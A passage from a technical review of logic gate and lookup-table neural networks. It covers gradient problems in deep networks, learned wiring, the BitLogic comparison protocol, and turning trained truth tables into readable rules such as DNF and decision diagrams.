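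They compared the pass-through start with starting each unit close to either AND or OR, which keeps the signals near 0 and 1 at every depth and lets all layers learn at once. In 80-layer networks on CIFAR-100, rounding lowered validation accuracy from 29.0% to 28.3% with the pass-through start, and from 27.6% to 18.6% with the AND-OR start. The result fits their explanation, although the two starts also give more weight to different gates.

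### Convolutional logic gate networks

The pass-through start made it possible to train much larger image classifiers. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* slides small trees of gates over an image. A two-level tree computes f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄)), using the same three gates at every position. After each block of trees, a fixed OR combines each square of four neighbouring outputs. During training, this OR takes the maximum of the four, so the largest output receives the full gradient.

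The biggest network has 61 million gates and reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10, where the best flat network had reached 62.14% with 5.12 million. It has 23 layers of logic, of which 15 are trainable. These are the results of changing one thing at a time in a version with 28.9 million gates:

| Version | Trainable layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 15 | 84.99% |
| Random start | 15 | 76.18% |
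| No OR pooling | 15 | 81.45% |
| Shallower trees | 13 | 84.13% |
| Shallower trees | 11 | 83.32% |
| Shallower trees | 9 | 82.68% |
| Shallower trees | 7 | 80.98% |

Training was unstable with a random start, and the 15-layer network did worse than a seven-layer network that used the pass-through start. Gerlach and colleagues found that the pass-through start also speeds up training in a much smaller convolutional network, for both gate mixtures and Walsh coefficients.

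The benefit of depth is harder to isolate because deeper networks also read more of the image at each step. A tree with three levels reads eight bits, while a tree with one level reads two. Deeper networks also keep more pass-through gates, which only copy an input, so they are effectively shallower than their layer count suggests. *ResoLUT* notes that training may replace a pass-through gate with another gate.

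### Removing the cancellation from the gate weights

Rüttgers and colleagues consider the pass-through start a partial fix, because a gate and its negation still have separate weights that can counteract each other. Row weights remove this redundancy and three quarters of the parameters. Rüttgers and colleagues attribute the 8.5-fold reduction in training steps in their 80-layer network to better gradients.

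Row weights alone do not solve the gradient problem. With a random start, the gradient still fell to 10^−16 over 40 layers, because the rows all start near 0.5 and the differences between them are small and have random signs. With the pass-through start, both versions had usable gradients, and the row version's were somewhat larger.

The gate mixture relies on having its gradients rescaled more than the row version does. In 12-layer networks on CIFAR-100, replacing the adaptive optimiser Adam with plain gradient descent lowered the gate mixture's accuracy from 31.0% to 18.3%, but lowered the row version's only from 32.5% to 30.9%.

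Rüttgers and colleagues then made their networks deeper by replacing each layer with several. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 after rounding:

| Network | Gate mixture | Row weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 12 layers | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Flat, 20 layers | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| Flat, 80 layers | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Convolutional, five times the original depth | 29.0% | 38.2% |

In the convolutional network, most of the difference comes from rounding, since the soft networks scored 36.5% and 39.3%. In the flat networks, the row version is about two points better at every depth, but neither version improves when the depth increases from 12 to 80 layers. Row weights prevent extra layers from doing much harm but don't make them useful. Rüttgers and colleagues suspect that the fixed random wiring and the coarse encoding of the input limit these networks.

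They also tried fixing some gates as permanent pass-throughs, so that part of the signal always reached the last layer. This gave the most stable gradients but lowered test accuracy from 27.4% to 26.3%, so better gradients alone are not enough to make a deep network more accurate.

### Information that later layers cannot recover

Every two-input gate discards information, since it receives up to two bits and outputs one. What it keeps depends on the gate. If A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time, the output contains this much information, in bits:

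| Gate | About A alone | About B alone | About A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-through gate preserves one of its inputs completely. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of the four input combinations, so later units receive the same value for all three. Stacking AND gates loses more information. The first layer outputs 1 in 1/4 of cases, the second in 1/16 and the third in 1/256, so the third layer's output is almost constant. A constant gate keeps no information about its inputs, which is a good reason for Mommen and colleagues to have excluded constant gates from their deep networks.

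Other units in the same layer may preserve what one unit discards, so the wiring matters too. If every unit copies a randomly chosen output from an equally wide layer below, on average about 37% of the outputs have no copy in the next layer. After twelve layers, only about 14% of the original bits survive, even though no unit has altered any of them.

An and colleagues measured how useful the information in each layer was by training a linear classifier on that layer's outputs. In randomly wired networks, the classifier's accuracy barely improved after the first few layers and then declined. Their alternative connects each gate to the unit at the same position in the layer below and to one bit of the original input:

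hᵢ(ℓ) = g(hᵢ(ℓ − 1), x_b)

Here hᵢ(ℓ) is the output of unit i in layer ℓ, and x_b is an input bit. Discarded information can re-enter at any layer. With this wiring, the linear classifier improved with depth, and test accuracy kept rising up to 150 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The new wiring also prevents gradients from cancelling between outputs. In a randomly wired network, each unit feeds two others on average, those feed four, and after 17 layers a single unit can influence more than 100,000 outputs. If one output contributes a gradient of 1 and another −0.8, only 0.2 remains. An and colleagues measure this cancellation by dividing the size of the combined gradient by the sum of the sizes of the separate gradients, which here gives 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11. In their design, every hidden unit leads to only one output, so the ratio is always 1.

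To separate these effects, they tested a network in which one input of each gate followed a fixed path and the other was still random. The early layers lost their usable gradient, just as they did in the fully random network, because the random inputs joined the paths together again. To protect a path, the second input of each gate on it must therefore come from somewhere other than another path.

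A drawback of the design is that, after 150 layers, an output depends on at most 151 of the 46,080 bits that encode a CIFAR image, and all the information from them must pass through one bit at each layer. Additional layers also let each output depend on more of the image, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Larger tables in deep networks

Gerlach and colleagues compared methods for training larger tables in a deep network. They deepened a four-layer CIFAR-10 network to twelve layers and gave its units two, four or six inputs. Only Walsh coefficients trained well at all three sizes. The extended finite differences of Bacellar and colleagues worked well with two inputs but much worse with four and six. LLNN, a row-weight method published by Ramírez and colleagues in 2025, learned more slowly than Walsh coefficients with two inputs and failed completely with four and six.

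Gerlach and colleagues attribute the trouble with finite differences to the approximate gradient. This is plausible because the estimate gives a larger share of the weight to other rows as the tables grow. The pair of rows that gives the true effect of flipping an input has a weight of 1, out of a total of 1.5 with two inputs, 3.75 with four and 10.5 with six. The resulting errors can accumulate over twelve layers.

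LLNN's failure probably has a different cause. If a unit's rows start at random values, the typical derivative for one input is about 0.21 with two inputs, 0.10 with four and 0.05 with six, because more differences cancel. Yet Rüttgers and colleagues trained six-input tables with row weights in a 12-layer network, using the pass-through start. On CIFAR-100, these tables reached a training accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 46.1% for two-input tables. Most of this improvement did not carry over to new images, where accuracy was 33.9% against 32.5%, but the row formula evidently does not prevent larger tables from learning.

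In the WARP paper's comparison, Walsh coefficients also do better than the method of Rüttgers and colleagues. This result is weaker evidence, because their code was unavailable and Gerlach and colleagues used approximate published figures instead of training the networks themselves.

A pass-through start works differently for Walsh coefficients because of the sigmoid. If a unit starts with a 0.9 probability of copying its input a correctly, its output is y = σ(ln 9 · (2a − 1)). Over many layers, a 1 settles at 0.75 and a 0 at 0.25, whereas in a gate mixture both drift to 0.5. But the gradient is weaker, since the derivatives over the first twelve layers multiply to about 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the gate mixture.

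### Where learned connections stop helping

If random wiring is part of the problem, learning the connections might make depth more useful. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, tested this with flat networks of up to four layers. Each gate input learns its connection through a softmax over a pool of candidates, as in the table networks of Mommen and colleagues. With 2,000 gates per layer on MNIST, these were the accuracies after rounding:

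| Candidates per input | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed wiring) | 87.09% | 90.82% | 93.69% | 95.38% |
| 8 | 94.29% | 96.97% | 97.47% | 97.59% |
| 32 | 96.38% | 97.50% | 97.83% | 97.71% |
| 128 | 97.02% | 97.66% | 97.67% | 96.92% |
| All | 97.25% | 97.37% | 96.13% | 92.00% |

Choosing from all possible connections works best with one layer and worst with four, where results varied by 1.5 points between runs. Networks with fixed wiring keep improving as layers are added, probably because a gate in the fourth layer can depend on 16 pixels, while one in the first layer depends on only two. Depth helps less when the wiring is learned, because even a single layer can pick out informative pixels.

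The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10 when the total number of gates stays constant. With 256,000 gates and fixed wiring, two layers reached 54.76%, compared with 52.48% for one layer. With 64,000 gates and fully learned wiring, two layers reached 55.75%, compared with 57.66% for one layer.

Fojcik and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible reason for the decline. Averaging may be another. If a gate input starts as an equal average of K independent random bits, its standard deviation is 0.5/√K, or 0.18 for 8 candidates and 0.011 for 2,000. Every gate in the next layer then receives values close to 0.5 for every image. Training accuracy in the four-layer networks would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would stay high under overfitting but fall if averaging led to poor optimisation.

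Results from the ten-layer gate networks of Mommen and colleagues favour the second explanation. Each gate could also take its inputs from anywhere in the previous layer, but the hard forward pass avoided averaging, and accuracy did not fall with depth. This evidence is limited because the hard pass was only one of several changes to training.

### Depth in units that hold a small network

Units that contain a small real-valued network have no gate weights, so gates and their negations can't cancel each other. Gradients can also flow through skip connections inside a unit, as in NeuraLUT, and the straight-through estimator between units does not shrink the gradients.

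The borders between units still cause two problems. The estimated gradient is biased at every border, and these errors can build up in a network with many layers. Units also lose information, since one with six two-bit inputs receives 12 bits and may output only two. A skip connection inside the unit can't prevent this loss, because its signal has to fit into the same two output bits.

The NeuraLUT experiments tested the effect of depth mainly inside the units. The MNIST ablation kept six layers of units throughout, so it does not show how accuracy would change with 12 or 40 layers. The NeuraLUT-Assemble ablation comes closer to testing depth across tables, because its skip connections run through whole trees of tables and mattered more in deeper trees.

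A direct test would train networks with 6, 12 and 24 layers of units, keeping the inner network and the number of units per layer fixed. Each depth would be trained with and without a running sum across the borders like the one in *ResoLUT*. If only the networks with the running sum improved with depth, the narrow borders would be the likely obstacle. If both kinds stopped improving at the same depth, the bias of the estimated gradient would be a more plausible cause.

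## Accuracy of the routes under one training protocol

The papers behind the accuracies reported so far each chose their own input code, connections, fan-in and output stage, so a higher score need not mean a better training route. Mommen and colleagues trained two layers of 4,000 two-input gates as gate mixtures with learned connections, and so did Bührer and colleagues in the first version of BitLogic. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, Mommen and colleagues' network scored 87.16% and BitLogic's 78.8%. The first group trained for 240 epochs and the second for 20, and they encoded the pixels differently. These differences in setup changed the score by about eight points, even though both groups used the same training route.

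### How much the other choices matter

For the first version of BitLogic, Bührer and colleagues changed one component of a two-layer network at a time and measured the accuracy on Fashion-MNIST:

| Component changed | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input code | 79.7% (sign only) | 83.8% (logarithmic thresholds) | 4.1 |
| Connections | 70.0% (learned from the whole layer) | 83.5% (learned from a small pool) | 13.5 |
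| Fan-in | 79.3% (two inputs) | 84.9% (six inputs) | 5.6 |
| Output stage | 80.9% (learned weights) | 83.5% (count of ones) | 2.6 |
| What the unit trains | 69.2% (Walsh coefficients) | 84.0% (rows, hard pass) | 14.8 |

The connections matter almost as much as the unit. If a paper introduces a new kind of unit together with learned connections, readers cannot tell from its score which of the two helped.

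These networks divide each class's count by a constant before the softmax, and the choice of constant can change accuracy by several percentage points. After five epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a constant of 50 gave a validation accuracy of 85.97%. With a constant of 1, the network overfitted, reaching 90.66% on the training data but only 80.72% on the validation data.

Datasets with the same name can differ too. Jet tagging has two common versions, both with 16 features and five classes. The one-input tables of Sun and colleagues reached 76.9% on one and 75.4% on the other, so comparing scores across the two versions could easily reverse the order of the methods.

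Network sizes are also hard to compare. The first version of BitLogic counts a table with n inputs as 2^n − 1 gates, so a two-input table counts as three gates there but as one in a logic gate network.

### The BitLogic protocol

BitLogic, which Bührer and colleagues published in revised form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, treats a table network as a combination of five choices: what each unit trains, how the units are connected, their fan-in, the input code and the output stage. Most of its experiments vary one choice and keep the others at a common setting. The common setting is a two-layer network in which each unit has four inputs, whose connections are learned from eight candidates. The input is a thermometer code with eight thresholds at quantiles of the training data, and the output stage counts the ones for each class.

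Every network trains for 100 epochs, with two random seeds per configuration. The units start from random weights rather than the pass-through initialisation that deep networks need. After training, the software extracts each unit's truth table and measures accuracy with those tables, so the scores include any loss from discretisation.

Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, so seven of the eight quantile thresholds are 0 and the last is about 0.706. Seven of each pixel's eight bits are therefore identical and record only whether the pixel is above 0. This code still gave higher accuracy than one with evenly spaced thresholds, which suggests that classifying MNIST digits depends little on shades of grey.

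### Eight kinds of unit on MNIST

The main comparison uses 32,000 units in each layer and varies what each unit trains. The table below gives the MNIST results next to the Fashion-MNIST results from the first version, which used 4,000 units per layer and 20 epochs. The number of trained parameters per unit is calculated from the totals that Bührer and colleagues report for the MNIST networks, and excludes connection weights. Accuracies are in per cent.

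| What the unit trains | Route | Trained numbers per unit | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows, soft pass | Direct | 16 | 97.11 | 83.5 |
| Rows, hard pass | Direct | 16 | 96.94 | 84.0 |
| Rows, finite differences | Direct | 16 | 96.94 | 73.0 |
| Walsh coefficients | Direct | 16 | 96.88 | 69.2 |
| Polynomial | Enumeration | 35 | 96.53 | 70.2 |
| Inner network | Enumeration | 49 | 96.22 | 81.7 |
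| Weighted sum | Enumeration | 5 | 95.84 | 70.8 |
| Gate mixture, two inputs | Direct | 16 | 93.53 | 78.8 |

On MNIST, the accuracies of the four methods that learn a four-input table directly are within 0.23 points of each other. This difference is within the sampling error, so their order means little.

Enumeration is somewhat less accurate than soft rows. Polynomials score 0.58 percentage points lower, and inner networks score 0.89 points lower, which amounts to 31% more misclassified digits.

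The inner networks must have lost accuracy in training or in the conversion to tables, because a lack of expressive power does not explain this difference. The 35 numbers in a polynomial unit match a polynomial of degree 3 in four inputs, which can represent almost every table. The 49 numbers in an inner network match one hidden layer of eight neurons, which can represent every table. A 16-row table has either at most eight ones or at most eight zeros, so eight neurons are enough to pick out each row with the less common value.

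The weighted sum can represent about 3% of the tables, yet on MNIST it trails soft rows by only 1.27 points. MNIST therefore requires little freedom in the choice of table.

#### Why hard and soft training tie

In a two-layer network with a hard forward pass, the second layer's rows receive the exact gradient, and only the signal to the first layer has to be estimated. Gerlach and colleagues warn that the gradient approximation behind finite differences can affect performance. It lowers accuracy by at most 0.17 points in these shallow networks, but in the twelve-layer networks described earlier, finite differences did much worse with four and six inputs.

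Soft training should also lose little accuracy to discretisation in networks this wide. In two-layer gate networks with fully learned connections, Mommen and colleagues found that the discretisation gap fell from 1.0 point with 1,000 gates per layer to 0.0 with 8,000. BitLogic's layers are four times as wide as those 8,000-gate layers.

#### Why the gate mixture trails

The gate mixture scores 3.58 points lower than soft rows, but it is the only unit with two inputs. In a two-layer network, a final unit can depend on at most 4 input bits if each unit has two inputs, and at most 16 if each has four.

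The Fashion-MNIST experiments separate the effect of fan-in from the effect of replacing gate mixtures with row weights. The gate mixture scored 78.8%, row weights with two inputs 79.3%, and row weights with four inputs 83.5%. Fan-in therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 4.7 points between the gate mixture and four-input rows. Mommen and colleagues also found almost no difference between gate mixtures and row weights on MNIST when both had two inputs.

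However, a two-layer network of two-input gates can score higher than BitLogic's 93.53%. Fojcik and colleagues reached 96.97% on MNIST with two layers of 2,000 gates, also with eight candidates per connection. BitLogic used 16 times as many gates and scored 3.4 points lower. Its shared settings apparently suit two-input units badly, perhaps because of the learning rate or the constant that divides the class counts. Fan-in explains most of the deficit under this protocol, but the deficit would probably be smaller with settings tuned for gates.

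#### Simpler tables from inner networks

Enumeration may produce networks that are easier to read. With 8,000 units per layer, networks whose tables were enumerated from inner networks needed about 58% as many gates as networks whose table rows were learned directly. Both kinds have the same number of tables of the same size, so the difference suggests that the inner networks learned simpler functions.

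Rows that never occur could also contribute, because directly learned tables may keep random bits there, which are hard to simplify. Marking the unused rows as don't-cares before simplifying both kinds of table would test this. If the difference in gate count disappeared, the two kinds of table would have equally simple functions on the rows that do occur.

### Rankings that depend on the recipe

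The routes rank very differently in the two accuracy columns. Walsh coefficients are last on Fashion-MNIST but only 0.23 points below the best result on MNIST. Finite differences trail soft rows by 10.5 points in one column and by 0.17 in the other. Only the two versions of row weights with the interpolated gradient do well in both.

The dataset, width and number of epochs changed between the two experiments, and Bührer and colleagues may also have improved the code. The weakest methods varied most between runs on Fashion-MNIST, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for Walsh coefficients and 1.9 for polynomials, compared with 0.1 for soft rows. Unstable or unfinished training would explain this variation better than a fixed limit on what these units can learn. If so, the first experiment mainly measures how quickly each method trains under settings it was not designed for, and the MNIST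 results are the better guide to final accuracy.

A shared protocol doesn't remove the influence of tuning, because the same settings may favour some methods over others. Soft rows are the default unit in BitLogic's experiments, and other groups get better results from much smaller networks. For example, Mommen and colleagues reached 98.55% on MNIST with 4,000 six-input tables whose connections came from eight candidates, while BitLogic's 64,000 four-input tables reached 97.11%.

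### Retraining six published methods

Bührer and colleagues also retrained six published methods with 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 units per layer on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Here each method keeps its own connections, fan-in and input code, and only the training recipe and the output stage are the same for all:

| Method | Connections | Fan-in | Bits per pixel, MNIST | Bits per colour value, CIFAR |
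|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate mixture | Random | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gate mixture (LILogic Net) | Learned from 32 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Walsh coefficients | Random | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Finite differences | Learned from all | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Polynomial | Random | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Inner network | Random | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| BitLogic's own choice (soft rows) | Learned from 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

BitLogic's own combination was the most accurate on MNIST. It had an advantage there, because Bührer and colleagues chose its unit, connections and input code from the best performers in their earlier MNIST experiments, which they had scored on the test images. They did not use the other three datasets to make that choice.

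Finite differences ran out of memory on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every width. Each image has 3,072 colour values of ten bits each, and connections are learned from all of them, so the first layer alone needs about 740 million connection weights for 4,000 units. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method ran only at the smallest width.

Few pairs of methods in this comparison differ in just one respect. Polynomials and inner networks differ only in the unit, so any difference between their results comes from what fills the table. The two gate mixtures differ only in their connections on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on the CIFAR datasets they also have different input codes. Walsh coefficients and the gate mixture may also differ in just one respect, but the paper gives conflicting values for their fan-in, with two inputs in its list of settings and four in the accompanying text. The gate mixture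 must have two inputs, but Walsh coefficients could have two or four.

Every method that learns its tables directly differs from every method that enumerates them in how it encodes inputs, and also in its connections, its fan-in or both. The retrained scores on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 therefore compare complete designs and do not isolate the effect of the route. The MNIST experiment, which used common settings, remains the best evidence on the routes themselves.

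The first version of BitLogic controlled for these differences even less. It listed its own flat network's 72.36% on CIFAR-10 next to the 60.98% that Fojcik and colleagues had published for theirs. The 11-point lead could come from any of the five choices or from the training recipe. BitLogic's flat networks scored 93.81% on Fashion-MNIST and 23.43% on CIFAR-100.

### What the protocol leaves out

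The comparison does not vary depth, which may matter little for flat networks. In the first version of BitLogic, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at two layers. *ResoLUT* reports the same peak for LILogic Net, and that penalising pass-through gates did not make its four-layer network better than a single layer. In the gate networks of Mommen and colleagues on MNIST, widening two layers from 1,000 to 8,000 gates raised accuracy from 96.3% to 98.7%, while going from two to six layers at the larger width raised it only to 98.8%.

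Depth helps more on some other tasks. On Yin-Yang, a toy problem of assigning points in a plane to four regions, Mommen and colleagues raised the accuracy of a network with 500 gates per layer from 94.4% to 98.6% by increasing its depth from one layer to six. The routes differ most in deep networks, where gradients shrink and discretisation gaps grow, so a near-tie at two layers does not predict how they would compare at twelve.

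Bührer and colleagues also left out procedures specific to individual methods. They wired the polynomial units randomly, whereas the later version of PolyLUT learns its connections. They trained the finite-difference method without its own training schedule, and the Walsh-coefficient method without its residual convolutional blocks. They therefore present the scores as tests of each method's units and connections, rather than as reproductions of its published results.

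The most important limit on enumeration in BitLogic's main comparison is that every connection carries a single bit. The original inner networks for MNIST used two-bit connections, and each used 802 trained numbers to fill a table of 4,096 rows. In BitLogic's comparison, 49 numbers fill 16 rows, so training the rows directly would be simpler. With 54,000 training images, about 3,400 address the average row of a 16-row table, compared with 13 for a 4,096-row table. Enumeration can infer rarely used rows from the others, but this helps little when most rows have plenty of examples.

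A fairer test would give both routes 12-bit addresses and the same connections. If inner networks generalise better across rows, their accuracy should improve relative to that of directly learned rows as the tables grow, most of all when there are few training images.

The first version of BitLogic also changed how the enumerated units train, giving them fractional inputs with no quantiser between layers and thresholding their outputs only after training. If the published version kept this change, its polynomial and inner-network scores include a rounding loss that real enumeration avoids, and the 0.58 and 0.89 points may overstate how much accuracy enumeration loses.

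### Comparisons on other tasks

Jet tagging allows a comparison of the routes in networks with multi-bit connections. Sun and colleagues reached 76.9% with one-input tables, and on the same version of the dataset they list 76.3% for directly learned tables trained with finite differences, 76.0% for KANELÉ and 75.5% for NeuraLUT-Assemble. The directly learned network's accuracy is therefore within the range of the enumerated ones. An ordinary arithmetic network with learned precision also reached 76.9%, so using tables need not reduce accuracy on this task. These designs differ in size, wiring and input code, and KANELÉ's score has not been corrected for the model selection on test data described earlier.

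*LogicNets vs. ULEEN* (Nag, Susskind and colleagues, 2024) compared an enumerated design, LogicNets, with a directly learned one, ULEEN, on four tasks. Each LogicNets unit computes a weighted sum. ULEEN trains the entries of a single layer of tables as real numbers, then converts each to a bit according to its sign. Its tables can have more inputs than usual because a hash function maps many input combinations to the same entry.

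| Task | LogicNets | ULEEN | Input bits, LogicNets | Input bits, ULEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks (UNSW-NB15) | 91.3% | 98.9% | 593 | 160 |
| Network attacks (BoT-IoT) | 88.6% | 99.4% | 68 | 272 |
| Jet tagging | 71.8% | 71.3% | 48 | 512 |
| Higgs particle detection | 64.8% | 64.2% | 112 | 336 |

ULEEN leads by 7.6 and 10.8 points on the network-attack tasks, and LogicNets leads by about half a point on the physics tasks. However, Nag and colleagues searched a grid of settings for ULEEN on every task, while they searched for good LogicNets settings only on Higgs detection, where LogicNets leads slightly. For LogicNets on the other tasks, they kept the published configurations on UNSW-NB15 and jet tagging, and used a network similar to the UNSW-NB15 one on BoT-IoT.

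The inputs differed as well. For jet tagging, LogicNets used three bits per feature and ULEEN used 32 thermometer bits. On UNSW-NB15, Nag and colleagues removed the non-numeric features for ULEEN, but the LogicNets design includes them.

The BoT-IoT score also depends on fewer distinct examples than it seems to. The full dataset has only 9,531 samples of normal traffic, and a tenth of them went into the test set. Nag and colleagues copied these roughly 950 samples until they made up half the test set, so each one appears about 230 times. Having so few distinct samples makes the score noisier, but not by enough to explain a lead of 10.8 points. The untuned LogicNets network is a more likely cause.

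## Turning a truth table into a rule

A table with four binary inputs has 16 rows. Listing them all describes the unit completely, but if the table is regular enough, a short rule gives the same outputs and is easier to read. Such rules are usually written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of terms, each an AND of inputs or negated inputs. Every table has a DNF, since one can write a term for each row that outputs 1, but that version is usually far longer than necessary.

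### Merging rows that differ in one input

Suppose a unit predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, from four yes-or-no inputs:

- A: the patient has had more than one earlier admission.
- B: the patient has had more than two earlier admissions.
- C: the patient is over 75.
- D: the patient lives alone.

A and B are two bits of a thermometer code for the same number. Suppose also that the trained unit outputs 1 when 2A + 2B + C + D is at least 4. Enumeration gives these 16 outputs:

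| A, B | C, D = 0, 0 | C, D = 0, 1 | C, D = 1, 0 | C, D = 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six rows output 1: 0111, 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. One term per row would give a rule with 24 conditions.

The Quine–McCluskey procedure, which dates from the 1950s, shortens such a rule. If two rows with output 1 differ in only one input, that input makes no difference there, and a dash can replace it. The procedure has three steps:

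1. Merge all pairs of rows that differ in one input. Here 1100 and 1101 give 110–, 1100 and 1110 give 11–0, 1101 and 1111 give 11–1, 1110 and 1111 give 111–, 1011 and 1111 give 1–11, and 0111 and 1111 give –111.
2. Merge the results in the same way, as long as their dashes are in the same places. Here 110– and 111– give 11––, and so do 11–0 and 11–1. The terms 1–11 and –111 cannot merge with anything.
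3. From the terms that cannot merge further, choose the smallest set that covers every row with output 1. Only 11–– covers 1100, only 1–11 covers 1011, and only –111 covers 0111, so the rule needs all three.

The result is "A and B, or A and C and D, or B and C and D", which has 8 conditions instead of 24.

The last step is harder when several terms cover the same rows, because the number of possible selections grows quickly. Benamira and colleagues can compute an optimal formula for Truth Table Net's tables with up to 12 inputs, but they settle for a compact one when a table has 13 to 16.

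### Rows that never occur

A patient with more than two earlier admissions also has more than one, so B cannot be 1 when A is 0. The four rows 0100, 0101, 0110 and 0111 therefore never occur. The procedure may treat these don't-care rows as ones when it merges rows, but the final rule does not have to cover them.

All eight rows with B = 1 can now merge into the term –1––. The row 1011 still needs the term 1–11, so the rule becomes "B, or A and C and D". The unit outputs 1 for patients with more than two earlier admissions, and for patients with more than one who are over 75 and live alone. This rule has half as many conditions as the previous one. Its output differs from the unit's on rows 0100, 0101 and 0110, but no patient can produce those rows.

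The saving can be larger when a table reads more bits of the same number. Six thermometer bits of one number have 64 combinations, but only seven of them occur.

### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents the function as a series of questions about its inputs. We start with one input and follow one of two arrows, depending on whether that input is 0 or 1, and repeat this until we reach an output. A full tree of questions for four inputs has 15 nodes. To shrink it, we remove any question whose two arrows lead to the same place and draw identical parts only once.

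For the original table, with the inputs in the order A, B, C, D, this leaves five nodes. If exactly one of A and B is 1, the output depends on whether C and D are both 1, so both paths can share the same two questions. The shortened rule needs only four nodes:

1. Is B true? If so, output 1.
2. Is A true? If not, output 0.
3. Is C true? If not, output 0.
4. Output 1 if D is true and 0 otherwise.

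The size of a diagram depends on the order of its questions. The rule "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄" takes four nodes in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, but six in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄. A diagram makes it easy to follow one patient to a decision, while a DNF is better for seeing all the separate reasons for an output of 1.

### Tables without a short rule

Some truth tables have no short DNF. Parity, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Any two of its rows with output 1 differ in at least two inputs, so no pair can be merged. With n inputs, the DNF needs 2^(n−1) terms of n conditions each, which is 8 terms and 32 conditions for four inputs, and 256 terms and 2,304 conditions for nine.

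Parity has a short description in ordinary words, and its decision diagram needs only 2n − 1 nodes, or 17 for nine inputs, because the diagram only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Most tables have no such short description. There are 2^512 tables with nine inputs but fewer than 2^259 DNFs with at most 50 conditions, since there are 18 possible conditions and each is followed by AND or OR, so at most one table in about 10^76 can have a rule that short. If trained units turn out to have short rules, it is because training favours unusually regular tables.

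### TT-rules

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) introduced TT-rules, the main early test of using enumerated tables as rules. TT-rules applies the convolutional blocks of Truth Table Net to tabular data, where each row is a person or a case and each column is a feature. A block slides along the row, reading at most nine binary columns at a time. After enumeration and minimisation, each position of the block gives a separate rule, written with the names of the columns at that position.

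Their example uses the four-input block from the section on enumeration, which computes "x₃, and none of x₀, x₁ and x₂". The columns are "male", "went to university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK", so the block fits in two positions:

- Born in the US, not male, did not go to university, and not married.
- Born in the UK, did not go to university, not married, and not born in the US.

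The last condition of the second rule is redundant, because nobody is born in both countries. Marking the four rows in which both birthplaces are true as don't-cares removes the condition. The example also shows a weakness of sliding a block over such data, because the order of the columns determines which features can appear in the same rule. That order is often arbitrary, unlike the order of pixels in an image.

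Each rule that is true then adds its weight to the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the higher score. A large version of the model uses real-valued weights, and a small version uses only weights of 0, 1 or −1, most of them 0.

#### Removing similar rules

Different blocks may learn nearly the same function, so Benamira and colleagues also compare the blocks' outputs. If two blocks agree at least 90% of the time, one replaces the other. If they disagree at least that often, the negation of one replaces the other. Unlike removing conditions with true don't-care rows, this step can change the network's predictions, because two 64-row tables that differ in six rows would count as the same.

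The two steps together had these effects on the small models, where size is the sum of the sizes of all the rules:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 84.6% | 84.2% | 909 | 673 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 66.4% | 66.4% | 343 | 155 |
| Diabetes (return to hospital) | 57.4% | 56.5% | 22,000 | 15,000 |

If the don't-care rows really never occur, the whole loss of accuracy comes from replacing similar rules.

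#### Accuracy and length against other rule learners

Benamira and colleagues compared TT-rules with several methods that learn rules without tables. Generalised linear rule models (GL) add up weighted AND rules. RIPPER builds a set of rules one condition at a time, and ORS searches for a good set by optimisation. HELOC is a dataset of home loan applications.

| Method | Compas: accuracy | Rules | Size | Adult: accuracy | Rules | Size | HELOC: accuracy | Rules | Size |
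|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GL | 68.5% | 16 | 20 | 85.2% | 16 | 23 | 73.2% | 104 | 104 |
| RIPPER | 56.0% | 12 | 576 | 83.3% | 43 | 14,154 | 69.1% | 17 | 792 |
| ORS | 67.0% | 11 | 460 | 84.4% | 9 | 747 | 70.4% | 16 | 1,888 |
| TT-rules, large | 68.7% | 42 | 4,893 | 85.1% | 288 | 22,896 | 73.3% | 807 | 103,763 |
| TT-rules, small | 66.4% | 13 | 155 | 84.2% | 130 | 673 | 72.7% | 82 | 574 |

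The large version is as accurate as GL, but its rules are about 250 to 1,000 times as long in total. The small version's rules are shorter than those of RIPPER and ORS on all three datasets. Compared with GL's, they are 0.5 to 2.1 points less accurate and 5 to 30 times as long. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that GL offers the better trade-off, but point out that it cannot handle more than two classes and that it failed on their largest datasets.

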